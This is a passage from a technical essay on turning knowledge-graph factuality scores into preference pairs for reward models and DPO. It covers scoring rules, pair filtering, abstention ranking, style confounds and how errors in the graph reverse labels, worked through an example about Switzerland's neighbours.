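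For each question, the model wrote several answers. The extractor turned each one into triples, and a program compared them with the graph's triples using **Jaccard similarity**, the number of items two sets have in common divided by the number of different items in both together. If the similarity reached a threshold, the triple counted as a match. The program also counted how many entities in the answer appeared in the graph. The reward was

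$$\text{reward} = \log(r_{\text{spo}} + \alpha\, r_e),$$

where $r_{\text{spo}}$ is the number of matching triples, $r_e$ the number of matching entities, and $\alpha$ a weight for the entities. The researchers then formed pairs from answers whose rewards differed by at least a set amount, dropped pairs whose preferred answer was repetitive, and trained the model with DPO rather than a separate reward model.

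Their printed example asks about the Yamanaka factors, proteins that can turn adult cells back into stem cells. One true answer explains what they are and names all four. The extractor finds five triples in it, and the reward is 1.61, the logarithm of 5. Another true answer gives the same explanation without the names. It yields one triple and a lower reward of 0.69, the logarithm of 2.

The formula counts matches and subtracts nothing for false statements, so an answer with five true claims and five invented ones could score at least as high as one with only the five true claims. A falsehood can even raise the score. Suppose the Swiss answers are written as full sentences, Wikidata is the graph, and only identical triples match. B and C each have four matching triples, but B mentions five entities, counting Switzerland, and C mentions six, because Slovenia is also in the graph. With $\alpha$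 at 0.5, B gets $\log 6.5$, or 1.87, and C gets $\log 7$, or 1.95, so C would become the chosen answer in the pair despite its error. E has no matches, and the logarithm of 0 is undefined, so abstentions need a special rule here too.

Jaccard similarity could also match false triples to true ones. If each triple is treated as a set of three parts, as the paper's notation suggests, then (Switzerland, shares border with, Slovenia) and (Switzerland, shares border with, Austria) share two of four distinct parts, so their similarity is 0.5. With a threshold of 0.5 or lower, Slovenia would be accepted as a match for Austria. Sets also have no order, so the false triple (France, capital of, Paris) has a similarity of 1 with the true triple (Paris, capital of, France).

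Jiang and colleagues rewarded only matches because their graphs were incomplete, and an error is hard to detect unless it conflicts with something in the graph. They note that others could add a penalty for conflicts.

Graph feedback produced small gains in ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with a reference text. The researchers trained on 500 questions from each of two datasets, the Chinese CMedQA and the English BioASQ, and tested on 1,000. Adding feedback to the otherwise complete system raised the score from 15.31 to 15.44 on CMedQA and from 23.79 to 24.21 on BioASQ. Without another training stage, which taught the model to turn triples into text, feedback raised the CMedQA score by about one point and left the BioASQ score almost unchanged.

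These measures depend more on similar wording than on truth, so the human evaluation is more relevant. People ranked the outputs of five versions of the system on 200 BioASQ questions. The complete system came first on all five criteria, including the correctness of its main point and freedom from invented facts. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because it comes from one dataset and a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model that is now very old.

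### Comparing whole graphs

Instead of counting matching triples, a program can compare the answer and the reference as two complete graphs. Kongzi, a language model for Chinese history, learned from a reward of this kind. As Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Kongzi*, describe it, an extractor builds a small graph from the model's answer, and a function $f$ turns both this graph and a reference graph checked by experts into **embeddings**, lists of numbers that represent their content. The reward is the cosine of the angle between the two:

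$$\cos\big(f(\mathcal{G}_{\text{model}}),\, f(\mathcal{G}_{\text{gold}})\big).$$

A cosine of 1 means the embeddings point in the same direction. Cosine similarity gives partial credit without a threshold and can give credit for related wording that a strict comparison would miss. But a slightly wrong answer is also closely related to the truth, and a good factuality score has to distinguish it from a correct one.

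A simple embedding $f$ that counts how often each entity and relation appears in the graph shows the difficulty. All five reference triples contain Switzerland and "shares border with", so these two dominate the result. The cosine is 1 for A, 0.99 for B, 0.98 for C and 0.90 for D, even though half of D's claims are false. Reversing a triple wouldn't change the score. Learned embeddings can represent direction, but they often place similar entities close together, so replacing Liechtenstein with Slovenia could lower the score even less.

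Yang and colleagues say that reversed relations and errors in time order receive a negative reward. But their formula contains only the cosine, and they describe $f$ in general terms, so it is unclear how the penalty would arise. They evaluated the trained model's answers but did not test how well the reward separates true graphs from nearly correct ones.

*VākQA* (2026), a study of spoken factual questions in Telugu, provides some indirect evidence. BLASER 2.0, an embedding-based measure, had a correlation below 0.5 with human scores, while Google's Gemini as a judge reached 0.86. This suggests that general similarity is a weak substitute for checking the fact in question, but it doesn't settle the matter for Kongzi because BLASER compares sentences, not graphs.

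During reinforcement learning, Kongzi's accuracy on a Chinese history test rose from 59.4% to 71.2% for the 0.5-billion-parameter version and from 87.6% to 90.4% for the 7-billion-parameter version. Three LLM judges also rated both versions higher for historical accuracy. But the reward also included terms for logical coherence, format and repetition, and the researchers report no run without the graph term, so its contribution to the improvement is unknown.

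## How do scores become ordered preference pairs?

A short program can turn factuality scores into preference pairs, but whoever writes it has to decide which pairs to keep and where to rank abstentions. These decisions can change what a reward model learns even when the scores stay the same.

### Every pair from one set of answers

Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, set out the basic recipe. The policy writes $n$ answers to each question, with enough randomness that they differ. A program scores the answers, forms every possible pair and marks the higher-scoring answer as chosen, dropping any pair whose scores are equal. A set of $n$ answers contains $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, so $m$ questions yield

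$$m \cdot \frac{n(n-1)}{2} - k$$

pairs, where $k$ is the number of ties.

The researchers first scored answers against Wikipedia text rather than a graph. GPT-3.5 split each answer into short claims, and a smaller model checked them against a Wikipedia article. The answer's score, called FActScore, was the share of claims the article supported. In a second version that used no reference, they turned each claim into a question, had a model answer it 20 times, and scored the claim by the share of answers that matched the most common one. Their training data covered 296 people, with ten short biographies each, and 900 medical questions, with six answers each. That allows up to 13,320 pairs of biographies and 13,500 pairs of medical answers. Professional fact-checkers need about nine minutes per biography, so checking all 2,960 by hand would have taken over 400 hours.

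Tian and colleagues used the pairs for DPO, without a separate reward model. After training on pairs scored against Wikipedia, Llama 2 7B averaged 17.1 correct claims and 2.0 false ones per biography, compared with 12.2 and 5.2 after ordinary fine-tuning on example answers. The share of correct claims in its medical answers rose from 64% to 78%. Human graders saw a similar improvement in Llama 1, whose biographies went from 58% to 85% correct.

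The recipe worked less well when Liu, Jaakkola and colleagues (2024) reran it on Llama 3 8B with their own data in *Fictitious Synthetic Data Can Improve LLM Factuality via Prerequisite Learning*. Only 31.9% of the claims in the resulting biographies were correct, slightly below the 32.7% from ordinary fine-tuning. A version with a separately trained reward model reached 33.2%. Before calculating these figures, the researchers removed vague claims, such as that a person "continues to influence and inspire new generations", because such claims had inflated some models' scores. This filtering may partly explain why the results differ from the earlier ones, although the models and data differed too. Vague claims are less likely to inflate scores based on a knowledge graph, because they yield no triple that the graph could confirm.

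Lin and colleagues followed the same recipe for FLAME. They had 4,950 biographies in groups of ten, which allows up to 22,275 pairs.

FActScore is a form of precision, so it doesn't measure what an answer leaves out. Answers A and B about Switzerland's neighbors both have a precision of 1.00 and would tie, although B omits Liechtenstein. F1 avoids the tie and ranks the answers in the order A, B, C, D, E.

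### Minimum gaps

Here are the ten pairs that F1 produces from the Swiss question:

| Pair (chosen over rejected) | F1 gap | Countries named (chosen, rejected) |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.11 | 5, 4 |
| A over C | 0.20 | 5, 5 |
| A over D | 0.71 | 5, 2 |
| A over E | 1.00 | 5, 0 |
| B over C | 0.09 | 4, 5 |
| B over D | 0.60 | 4, 2 |
| B over E | 0.89 | 4, 0 |
| C over D | 0.51 | 5, 2 |
| C over E | 0.80 | 5, 0 |
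| D over E | 0.29 | 2, 0 |

A narrow gap between two scores may come from a grading mistake, so builders often require a **minimum gap**. A minimum of 0.1 removes only one pair from the Swiss question, B over C. But that is the pair that compares an omission with a falsehood, since B leaves out Liechtenstein while C replaces it with Slovenia. In the other nine pairs, B and C both lose to A and beat D and E, so training on those pairs does little to make a reward model score B above C.

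Longer lists make the problem worse. Suppose the reference has $N$ entities. One answer leaves out a single entity, and another replaces that entity with a false one. The gap between their F1 scores is

$$\frac{N-1}{N(2N-1)},$$

which is 0.11 for four entities, 0.09 for five and 0.05 for ten. A minimum gap of 0.1 therefore removes this type of pair from every question with five or more correct entities. It doesn't protect well against grading mistakes either, because one misgraded country changes the F1 of any of the answers A to D by at least 0.2.

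Published experiments give builders only loose guidance, because most measured general answer quality or even image quality. In *Towards Self-Improvement of Diffusion Models via Group Preference Optimization* (2025), researchers trained an image generator on sets of four images, or six pairs per set. Training on only the pair with the widest score gap worked better than training on all six, and training on only the pair with the narrowest gap worked worst. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) also reports that pairs with small gaps train language models poorly. But in that study, the best rejected answer was about two standard deviations below the average score, rather than the lowest-scoring one.

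A larger test suggests that the exact threshold matters little. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026) raised the minimum gap from one point to five on its grading scale, which cut the number of pairs from 148,764 to 1,815. The trained model's win rate against GPT-4o stayed between 36.6% and 39.0%. Every run used a filter, so the experiment doesn't show whether filtering helped.

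The level of the scores can matter as well as the gap between them. *AIR* (2025) found that a pair scored 9 and 7 is more useful than a pair scored 3 and 1. Pairs whose chosen answers score high beat pairs whose chosen answers score low by about nine points across several tests. For the Swiss question, this suggests that A over C is a more useful pair than D over E, even though its gap is narrower. For safety training, *Patching LLM Like Software* (2025) requires both a minimum gap and a chosen answer that is acceptable in its own right. A similar rule for factuality would drop D over E, because D wrongly says that Spain borders Switzerland.

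These findings don't justify dropping the pair that ranks B over C. When an LLM judge rates two answers 7 and 8 for overall quality, the difference may be noise. But B and C differ by 0.09 because one names a wrong country and the other doesn't, which can be checked on a map. For factuality, it makes more sense to filter pairs by what the answers contain than by the size of their score gap.

*Mask-DPO* (2025) does this with scores from a model that checks each sentence of an answer. It discards a pair if the two answers are identical, if the chosen one contains no correct fact, or if the rejected one contains no incorrect fact. Applied to the Swiss answers, these rules keep five pairs: A over C, A over D, B over C, B over D and C over D. Every rejected answer in these pairs contains a falsehood. But the rules remove A over B, so no pair teaches the model to prefer complete answers, and they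 also remove every pair with an abstention.

*Mask-DPO* also changes the training so that the model learns only from the correct sentences of the chosen answer and the incorrect sentences of the rejected one. In the pair that prefers C over D, this would stop the model from learning to repeat C's claim about Slovenia, if that claim had its own sentence.

### Margins in the loss

A builder can also keep the narrow pairs and give them less weight. One way is to add a **margin** $m$ to the Bradley–Terry loss, with a larger $m$ for pairs with a wider gap:

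$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, \text{chosen}) - r(x, \text{rejected}) - m\big).$$

The reward model now has to separate the two scores by an extra $m$ to reach the same loss. In the earlier example, with scores of 2.0 and 0.5, a margin of 1 raises the loss from about 0.20 to 0.47.

*Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* points out that without a margin, every pair has a weight of one half at the first DPO update, however far apart its two scores are. The same is true of a reward model that initially gives both answers equal scores. If the margin $m$ is the F1 gap, the starting weight becomes $\sigma(m)$, which is 0.73 for A over E and 0.52 for B over C. The narrow pair still counts about 70% as much as the widest one.

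The margin's scale needs tuning for each dataset. *ξ-DPO* (2026) tested a different loss with a margin, setting its size from the spread of gaps in the data. On a dataset with small gaps, a margin near the very top of that spread made the model repeat itself. On a dataset with wide gaps, a margin at the 95th percentile was too low and weakened the results. A margin that works for questions with a single answer may therefore be wrong for questions about long lists.

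### How many pairs per question

Forming every pair gives some questions far more influence than others. Suppose each answer scores 1 or 0. If $c$ of the $n$ answers are correct, the question yields $c(n-c)$ pairs. With ten answers, that is 25 pairs if five are correct, nine if only one is wrong, and none if all are correct. Questions that the policy gets right about half the time would dominate the training data, so a builder may want to cap the pairs from each question. A cap also reduces the overlap between pairs that caused overfitting in the InstructGPT project.

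The simplest cap keeps only the best and worst answers. The developers of *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a family of open models, built 245,898 pairs for general training this way, using answers from models that varied widely in ability. On a scale from 1 to 5, 87% of the chosen answers scored at least 4.9, and 97% of the rejected ones scored below 2. The average gap was 3.77 out of a possible 4.

Such pairs have reliable labels, but a reward model learns little from them about small mistakes. For the Swiss question, answer A has the highest F1 and E the lowest, so the only remaining pair compares a complete answer with "I don't know", and neither contains a false statement. A cap would probably work better for factuality if the program chose pairs by the type of mistake and kept at least one in which a true but incomplete answer beats a false one.

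### Where "I don't know" belongs

F1 ranks the abstention E below D, which falsely names Spain. *Rejection Improves Reliability* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) instead ranks a correct answer above a refusal and a refusal above a wrong answer. Its method, reinforcement learning from knowledge feedback (RLKF), includes a separately trained reward model, so it comes close to the full chain from reference answer to trained policy. But the reference answers came from a calculator and from TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, not from a knowledge graph.

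Each question yields one pair. The policy answers the question several times, and the number of correct answers decides what goes into the pair:

- If all the answers are correct, a correct answer beats a refusal.
- If some are correct, a correct answer beats a wrong one.
- If none are correct, a refusal beats a wrong answer.

If the policy never refuses, the program inserts one of 50 refusals written by ChatGPT. A refusal is the preferred response only on questions the policy can't answer, so the reward model has to learn which questions those are. The pairs therefore suit one particular policy. Pairs built for a weak model would probably teach a stronger one to refuse questions it could answer.

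Xu and colleagues used Llama 2 Chat 7B as both the policy and the starting point for the reward model. They trained the reward model on general helpfulness pairs first, then on their new pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss. At first it correctly ordered only 50% of the arithmetic pairs in which a refusal should rank above a wrong answer, no better than chance. Training on arithmetic pairs raised this to 83%.

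The trained policy became much more cautious. On TriviaQA, its wrong answers fell from 38.8% to 18.1%, while its correct answers fell from 58.9% to 50.1%. It lost roughly one correct answer for every 2.4 wrong ones it avoided, which is worthwhile only if wrong answers are harmful enough. Prompting the original model to be careful did worse on both measures, with 42.4% correct and 36.3% wrong.

To apply this order to the Swiss answers, a builder has to define "wrong" for a partly correct list. Under the strict prompts based on SimpleQA, B, C and D are all incorrect. B would then rank below E, and a reward model would learn that saying nothing is better than naming four true neighbors. If an answer is wrong only when it contains a false statement, and answers within each group are ranked by F1, B stays above E. Only two pairs then reverse from the original F1 order, because E now ranks above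 C and D.

Some users would still prefer C, with four correct countries and one error, to no answer at all. A points system can reflect that preference. If each correct country adds one point and each false one subtracts two, A scores 5, B scores 4, C scores 2, E scores 0 and D scores −1.

| Rule | Order | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | A, B, C, D, E | 10 |
| Correct, abstain, wrong (incomplete counts as wrong) | A, E, then B, C and D tied | 7 |
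| Correct, abstain, wrong (only falsehoods count as wrong) | A, B, E, C, D | 10 |
| One point per correct country, minus two per false one | A, B, C, E, D | 10 |

The points system also makes the gap between B and C twice as wide as the gap between A and B, so a minimum gap would no longer remove the pair B over C first. It discourages guessing too, because adding a country raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above two thirds, compared with about 44% for the fifth country under F1.

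### Orders that don't come from a factuality score

Some researchers order their pairs by something other than the accuracy of each answer. *CoTKR* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) ranks pieces of background text. Its system retrieves triples from Freebase, has one model rewrite them as prose, and gives the prose to a second model that answers the question. To train the rewriting model, the researchers sample several versions of the prose and count how many reference entities each contains. The version with the most is the chosen text, and the one with the fewest is the rejected text. If the counts tie, a program selects the two versions that differ most in meaning. The second model then answers the question from each of the two, and ChatGPT judges which answer is better.

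Counting entities takes little compute, but it measures only recall. B and C would tie with four correct countries each, and a text that listed every country in Europe would tie with A. This is less of a problem for background text, since the second model can ignore anything irrelevant. If used to rank final answers, counting would reward guessing even more than F1 does.

Wu and colleagues had ChatGPT paraphrase every chosen text, with access to the reference answer, and then trained the rewriting model with DPO. With Llama 3 8B rewriting the triples and ChatGPT answering, accuracy on the GraphQuestions test rose from 53.2% to 56.4%. An answer counted as correct if it contained at least one reference entity. Without the paraphrasing, accuracy reached only 54.7%, so about half of the gain depended on it.

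In KnowPAT, the order depends on what information the model received. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023) developed the method for customers' questions about cloud-computing products in *Knowledgeable Preference Alignment for LLMs in Domain-specific Question Answering*. A program finds the triples in a product knowledge graph that are most similar to the question. The model writes one answer with the top $k$ triples in its prompt, one with no triples, and one with the next $k$ triples, which look relevant but usually aren't. An expert's answer ranks first, followed by these three in that order. In a second set, meant to teach style, the expert's answer ranks above those from ChatGPT, ChatGLM-6B and Vicuna-7B, which are ranked in that order by the models' general ability.

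No step checks whether an answer is correct, so the order is plausible on average but can easily be wrong for a single pair. A model that can already name Switzerland's neighbors would write Answer A with or without the triples, and the rule would still label one copy as better than the other. The rule could even rank a wrong answer written with good triples above a correct answer written without any.

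KnowPAT's training loss uses all four answers at once. Some earlier methods used a loss of the form $\max(0, \lambda - S_i + S_j)$, where $S_i$ and $S_j$ are the policy's own scores for the better and worse answers. This loss falls to zero once $S_i$ exceeds $S_j$ by $\lambda$, and the pair then stops affecting the policy. Zhang and colleagues replaced it with a loss that keeps lowering the worse answer's score.

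On the cloud-computing questions, KnowPAT scored 11.1 on BLEU-4 and 19.6 on ROUGE-L, compared with 8.4 and 17.8 for the best competing method. Removing the answers ranked by knowledge lowered BLEU-1 from 22.6 to 16.1. But BLEU and ROUGE measure shared wording rather than factuality, and Answer C shares all but one word with A. Zhang and colleagues warn that these scores can't fully reflect meaning. They also had people compare KnowPAT's answers with those of other methods, and KnowPAT won or tied most of the time. But people chose the better answer overall, so this didn't test accuracy either.

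A third approach is to damage a correct answer. *KnowTuning* (Lyu, Yan and colleagues, 2024) uses GPT-3.5 to split the answer into single facts, then makes three worse versions by deleting some facts, changing facts into false ones, or shuffling their order. Each worse version becomes the rejected answer in a pair, and a rephrased version of the original becomes the chosen one.

This method would work well with a knowledge graph. A program could delete Liechtenstein from Answer A to get B, or replace it with Slovenia to get C. Each change would be known exactly, so there would be no need to extract and grade claims afterwards. Shuffling is less useful for factuality, because a list of neighbors is equally true in any order.

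Lyu and colleagues compared their method, KnowTuning, with Tian and colleagues' recipe on Llama 2 7B. On general questions, KnowTuning gave 14.4 correct and 2.4 false facts per answer, while the older recipe gave 11.3 and 1.9. The share of correct facts was almost the same (85.9% and 85.4%), so most of the benefit was fuller answers. The pairs with altered facts seemed to help accuracy a little. When the researchers left them out, GPT-4 rated the model's answers less factual than the full version's in 21% of comparisons and more factual in 8.5%, with ties in the rest.

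Invented errors may also differ from the policy's real mistakes. A reward model could learn to detect the kind of false fact that GPT-3.5 writes on request and still miss the policy's own errors. PretrainRL avoids this by using beam search to find wrong answers to which the policy assigns high probability.

### When style gives away the label

Another weakness of KnowTuning's pairs is that the two answers differ in style. The chosen answer is smooth prose, while the rejected one is a string of short sentences joined together, so a model can often tell them apart without checking any facts. CoTKR has a similar problem, since all of the chosen texts and none of the rejected ones are in ChatGPT's wording. A reward model trained on such pairs could score well by recognising style rather than factual accuracy.

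The label can correlate with length even if all the answers come from the same policy. In eight of the ten Swiss pairs, the chosen answer names more countries than the rejected one. In A over C, the numbers are equal. The shorter list wins only in B over C, the pair that a minimum gap of 0.1 removes. A reward model could then order eight of the remaining nine pairs by counting countries, and no pair would contradict this rule. Ranking abstentions above falsehoods helps, because the shorter answer then wins in two more pairs, E over C and E over D.

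Tian and colleagues also found that GPT-4 rated the trained Llama 1 as less conversational than the ordinary fine-tuned model in 77.5% of 40 comparisons. Plain sentences may contain fewer errors, which would make the plainer style a reasonable by-product. The model may also have learned partly from the tone of the chosen answers.

In *Style-Debiased DPO*, Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026) show that DPO can make a model less accurate when many preference pairs differ only in style. They first trained a language model on texts containing new facts. For each question, they then used the reference answer as the chosen response and the model's own answer as the rejected one. On AToKE, a test about facts that change over time, 85% of the rejected answers were factually correct, so those pairs differed only in style. DPO taught the model to avoid its own correct answers, and its overall accuracy fell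 from 88.5% to 73.8%.

Dropping the style-only pairs doesn't solve the problem, because the reference answer's style still wins in every pair that remains. Yamamoto and Kawahara keep these pairs but swap their labels, so that the model's own style wins in them. Let $p$ be the share of pairs with a real factual difference. Each swapped pair gets the weight

$$w = \frac{p}{1-p}.$$

For example, if two of five pairs have a factual difference and three differ only in style, $p$ is 0.4 and $w$ is 2/3. The two factual pairs push the model toward the reference style with a total strength of 2. The three swapped pairs push it the other way with a strength of $3 \times 2/3$, also 2. The effects of style cancel, leaving the factual difference in the first two pairs.

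With this correction, accuracy on AToKE rose to 98.2%. On QuALITY, a test of questions about long stories, the model scored 56.2% before DPO and 59.2% after corrected DPO. Ordinary DPO stayed below 57%, even when the researchers filtered out pairs whose rejected answer was correct. A method that corrects only for length reached 57.3%, so length explains only part of the problem. The AToKE result comes from a single training run, although two other models showed the same pattern. On QuALITY, three runs averaged 58.6%, with a standard deviation of 1.75 points, so the gain there is less certain.

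The cancellation is exact only at the start of training, and only if the style difference is about the same in every pair. The method also relies on an LLM judge, here GPT-5 mini, to identify which rejected answers are correct. Yamamoto and Kawahara applied the method to a policy trained with DPO. The Bradley–Terry loss has the same form, so the correction should also work for a separate reward model, but they didn't test this.

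A pipeline that scores both answers against a graph should label far fewer correct answers as rejected, since two fully correct answers usually tie. The basic recipe discards these ties, but they could be useful. Yamamoto and Kawahara describe an earlier method called tie training, which adds pairs with equal content but different style and labels them at random. Researchers had to construct such pairs by hand, whereas a graph-based scorer finds them automatically whenever two answers name the same entities in different words. A builder worried about style could keep some of these pairs and label them at random, so that the reward model can't lower its loss by favoring a particular wording.

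## What happens when the graph is wrong or incomplete?

The scoring and pairing methods described so far all trust the reference answer. If the reference is wrong, they can favor answers that repeat its error over answers that are true. Four kinds of fault can cause this:

- **A false triple** states something that was never true. Wikidata gave 2015 as the founding year of Makran Medical College, but Wikipedia gives 2017.
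- **A missing triple** leaves a true fact out. A graph might list only four of Switzerland's five neighbors.
- **An outdated triple** used to be true. Wikidata still placed the headquarters of Roku in Los Gatos years after the company moved to San Jose in 2019.
- **A mismatched question** doesn't clearly ask for the fact in its triple. "In what year was Putnam founded?" could refer to a town in Connecticut or to Putnam County.

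Li (2026) found the three Wikidata cases while checking questions for *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, a test that estimates a language model's size from how many obscure facts it knows. The faults need different repairs. For example, checking a second source can reveal a false triple, but it can't fix the Putnam question, because that triple is correct.

### Error rates in knowledge graphs

Li audited 557 questions whose answers came from Wikidata and changed 119 of them, or 21%. Vague wording was the most common problem. Li reworded 64 questions by adding a country or region, replaced 51 with new ones, and corrected the answers to only four.

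While looking for replacements, Li compared about 120 Wikidata facts with other sources on the web. The share that passed varied widely by relation:

| Relation | Passed | Usual fault |
|---|---|---|
| River mouth | 100% | None found |
| Founding year | about 95% | Li's own program took the wrong date |
| Founder | 75% | An organization instead of a person |
| Creator of a sculpture | about 70% | The foundry instead of the sculptor |
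| Screenwriter | 50% | The author of the story instead of the script |
| Headquarters | 25% | Outdated |

These figures probably make Wikidata look worse than it is. Each comes from a small number of checks, and many of the checks covered questions that almost every language model had failed. A question with a wrong reference answer is more likely to be in that group, because a model that gives the true answer is marked wrong.

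The same effect is a problem for preference pairs. Under the RLKF rule described earlier, when the policy always fails a question, the resulting pair has a refusal ranked above the "wrong" answer. If the reference is at fault, this pair trains the model to withhold something it knows. Li's audit found such cases. The corrected questions proved easier than they had seemed, because some models marked wrong had been right.

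In a larger audit, *Validating DBpedia Triple Sets for Natural Language Generation* (Andrade, Mille and colleagues, 2026) used a program to check about 600,000 triples from DBpedia, a graph extracted from Wikipedia, for contradictions between types. For example, one triple gives a man's occupation as Baghdad, which is a city. On average, 86% of the triples in each topic had no contradiction for 1,000 important subjects, and 80% for a wider list of about 10,000 subjects.

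These figures aren't error rates either, because the check can reject true triples and accept false ones. It rejects a true triple that puts Parker Dam on the Colorado River, because the relation requires its subject to be a place and the graph classifies it as a dam. It would accept a false border between Switzerland and Slovenia, since both are countries.

### Error rates in question sets

Question sets built on knowledge graphs can introduce their own errors. In *Diagnosing and Addressing Pitfalls in KG-RAG Datasets*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) manually checked over 1,000 questions and their answers from 16 public datasets. On average, 57% were correct, with 52% correct for WebQSP and 49.3% for Complex WebQuestions, two of the most widely used datasets.

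Some of the faults had little to do with the graph. In WebQSP, the answer to a question about where Andy Murray started playing tennis is "2005". Another question is about what George Wilson does for a living, but several athletes and a character in *The Great Gatsby* share that name. Other answers were out of date, such as one that gave Ollanta Humala as the current president of Peru, though he left office in 2016. Both datasets are built on Freebase, which closed that same year, so more of their answers will go out of date.

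The 57% figure therefore describes whole datasets, and the error rate of the underlying graphs could be much lower. It is also imprecise for individual datasets, because the researchers checked only 60 questions from most of them. But it weakens any result that depends on these references, including GPT-4o's scores on Complex WebQuestions mentioned earlier. If about half of that dataset's questions or answers are faulty, those scores are a poor measure of how often GPT-4o was right.

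FreeBaseQA was the cleanest set in the audit, with 98.7% correct. But its questions are easy enough that GPT-4o answered 90% of them without help, so they would yield few preference pairs.

### Sorting a model's failures

When a model's answer disagrees with the graph, either could be wrong. Fonseka and Jha (2026), in *Repair Before Reinforce*, tried to find out which. They used two medical graphs that a program had extracted from research papers. One had 6,018 triples about gastroparesis, a disorder that slows stomach emptying, and the other had 5,954 about diabetes.

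For every triple, a language model wrote one multiple-choice question for training and another for testing. The researchers trained Qwen3-14B on the first set and tested it on the second. They did this twice for each disease, once with questions written from the triple alone and once with related triples as context. The four models answered between 96% and 98% of the test questions correctly and failed 732 in total.

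A judge, the language model Qwen3.6-27B, sorted the failures into three groups:

| Verdict | Meaning | Failures | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid triple | The triple is false, poorly supported or too ambiguous | 96 | 13% |
| Bad question | The triple is sound, but the question doesn't test it properly | 219 | 30% |
| Missing knowledge | Both are sound, and the model failed to learn the fact | 417 | 57% |

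By this count, 43% of the apparent mistakes came from faulty data. A pipeline that treated the graph as correct could have used those answers as the rejected responses in preference pairs.

Fonseka and Jha removed the invalid triples, replaced the bad questions, and trained the models further on the missing knowledge. A second judge, Qwen3-32B, then reviewed the triples that the models still got wrong after three rounds of extra training. It marked another 100 as invalid, more than the first judge had found. The triples it reviewed included some that the first judge had accepted, so the first judge probably missed many faults, and the models were probably trained on false or doubtful facts for several rounds.

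Even the two counts together don't give the graphs' error rate, because the judges saw only triples for which a model hadn't given the expected answer. The models were trained and tested on the same triples, so if a model had learned a false one, it would give the expected answer and the triple would not be reviewed. Errors that a reward model learned from a graph's pairs would likewise go undetected in tests against that graph.

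The repair made later training more effective. Fonseka and Jha trained both the original and the repaired models with reinforcement learning, then tested them on questions that needed three to five hops. Accuracy rose by an average of 0.4 percentage points for the original models and 2.1 points for the repaired ones. But the repaired models had also received extra training on difficult facts, so removing false triples may explain only a small part of the difference.

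### Missing facts and made-up falsehoods

Under the open-world assumption, a statement missing from the graph may still be true. This is a particular problem for **made-up negatives**, supposedly false statements that a program creates by altering true triples.

Cui (2026), in *Bridging Structure and Semantics*, uses a common method to train a program that detects false triples. Cui takes a triple from Freebase, randomly replaces one entity or the relation, and discards the result if the graph already contains it. Cui labels the remaining altered triples "false" but warns that a triple's absence from the graph doesn't prove it false.

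Suppose a program uses this recipe to write a false answer about Switzerland's neighbors, but the graph lacks the border with Liechtenstein. The program takes the graph's list of Austria, France, Germany and Italy and adds a country that isn't on it. If it adds Liechtenstein, the supposedly false answer is the only complete one.

One of Cui's own examples may be mislabeled. A made-up triple lists Buenos Aires as a place where the film *The Grudge* was released. The dataset labels the triple false, though the film could easily have opened there. Cui's program scored the triple 0.9998 out of 1, which counted as a serious error.

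Random swaps can also produce negatives that are too easy to spot. In another of Cui's examples, a film-release triple has a person, Bruce Cohen, as its subject. A reward model trained on such negatives could learn to check entity types without learning to recognize plausible falsehoods.

Made-up negatives are safer for relations that allow only one value. If a triple correctly gives someone's birth year as 1950, then 1951 is false. For a relation that allows many values, such as which countries border another, the builder first needs evidence that the graph lists them all.

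### How one triple reverses a pair

A single missing or wrong fact in the graph can change how the five Swiss answers rank. The table gives each answer's F1 score with a correct graph, with a graph that lacks Liechtenstein, and with a graph that wrongly includes Slovenia.

| Answer | Correct graph | Liechtenstein missing | Slovenia added |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: all five | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| B: all but Liechtenstein | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
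| C: Slovenia instead of Liechtenstein | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| D: Spain and France | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| E: "I don't know" | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

If the graph is missing Liechtenstein, the reference has four countries. B matches it exactly and scores 1.00. A lists those four plus Liechtenstein, so its F1 is $2 \times 4 / (5 + 4)$, or 0.89. So B, the incomplete answer, is chosen over A, the complete one. A also ties with C, which removes the pair that should teach the reward model to reject Slovenia. Requiring a minimum score gap of 0.1 wouldn't remove the reversed pair, because its gap is 0.11.

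Scoring rules that penalize falsehoods more heavily than F1 does are even worse here, because they depend more on a complete graph. Under the points system, which subtracts two for each false country, B scores 4 and A scores 2. Under a rule that ranks any answer containing a false statement below an abstention, "I don't know" ranks above the complete and correct list.

The false triple for Slovenia makes C tie with A and beat B, so the reward model learns to score an answer that invents a neighbor above one that omits a neighbor.

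### Random and systematic errors

How much harm a wrong label does depends on whether other labels correct it. Suppose that with a correct graph, one answer would win a comparison with probability $p$, and that something then flips each label at random with probability $e$. The answer wins the observed comparison if it won originally and the label stayed the same, or if it lost and the label flipped:

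$$p(1-e) + (1-p)e = (1-2e)p + e.$$

With $p = 0.95$ and $e = 0.1$, the observed probability is $0.8 \times 0.95 + 0.1$, or 0.86.

The Bradley–Terry loss is smallest when the reward model's prediction matches the observed probability $q$, which requires a score gap of $\log\frac{q}{1-q}$. When label flips lower $q$ from 0.95 to 0.86, the gap shrinks by more than a third, from about 2.94 to 1.82. The better answer still scores higher as long as fewer than half of the labels flip.

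More data can therefore overcome random flips. A flip rate of $e$ multiplies the distance between the observed probability and one half by $1-2e$. For close comparisons, a builder then needs about $1/(1-2e)^2$ times as many pairs to detect the same preference, which is 1.6 times as many at a flip rate of 10% and four times as many at 25%. A builder who knows $e$ can also correct the loss by replacing the predicted probability $\sigma$ with $(1-2e)\sigma + e$, which returns the fitted gap to 2.94.

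A missing triple has a different effect because it flips every comparison between A and B. This makes $e$ equal to 1 for that pair, so the formula gives $1-p$, or 0.05. The fitted gap becomes −2.94, and the reward model ranks A and B in the wrong order with the same confidence it should have had in the right one. Adding more answers to the same question repeats the error.

The average flip rate doesn't distinguish random label errors from errors concentrated on one question. With ten questions of 20 pairs each, flipping 10% of the labels at random leaves about 18 correct pairs per question. If a wrong reference instead reverses all 20 pairs for one question, the flip rate is still 10%, but the reward model learns nine facts correctly and one backwards. Test pairs from the same graph contain the same error, so the reward model would still score very well on them.

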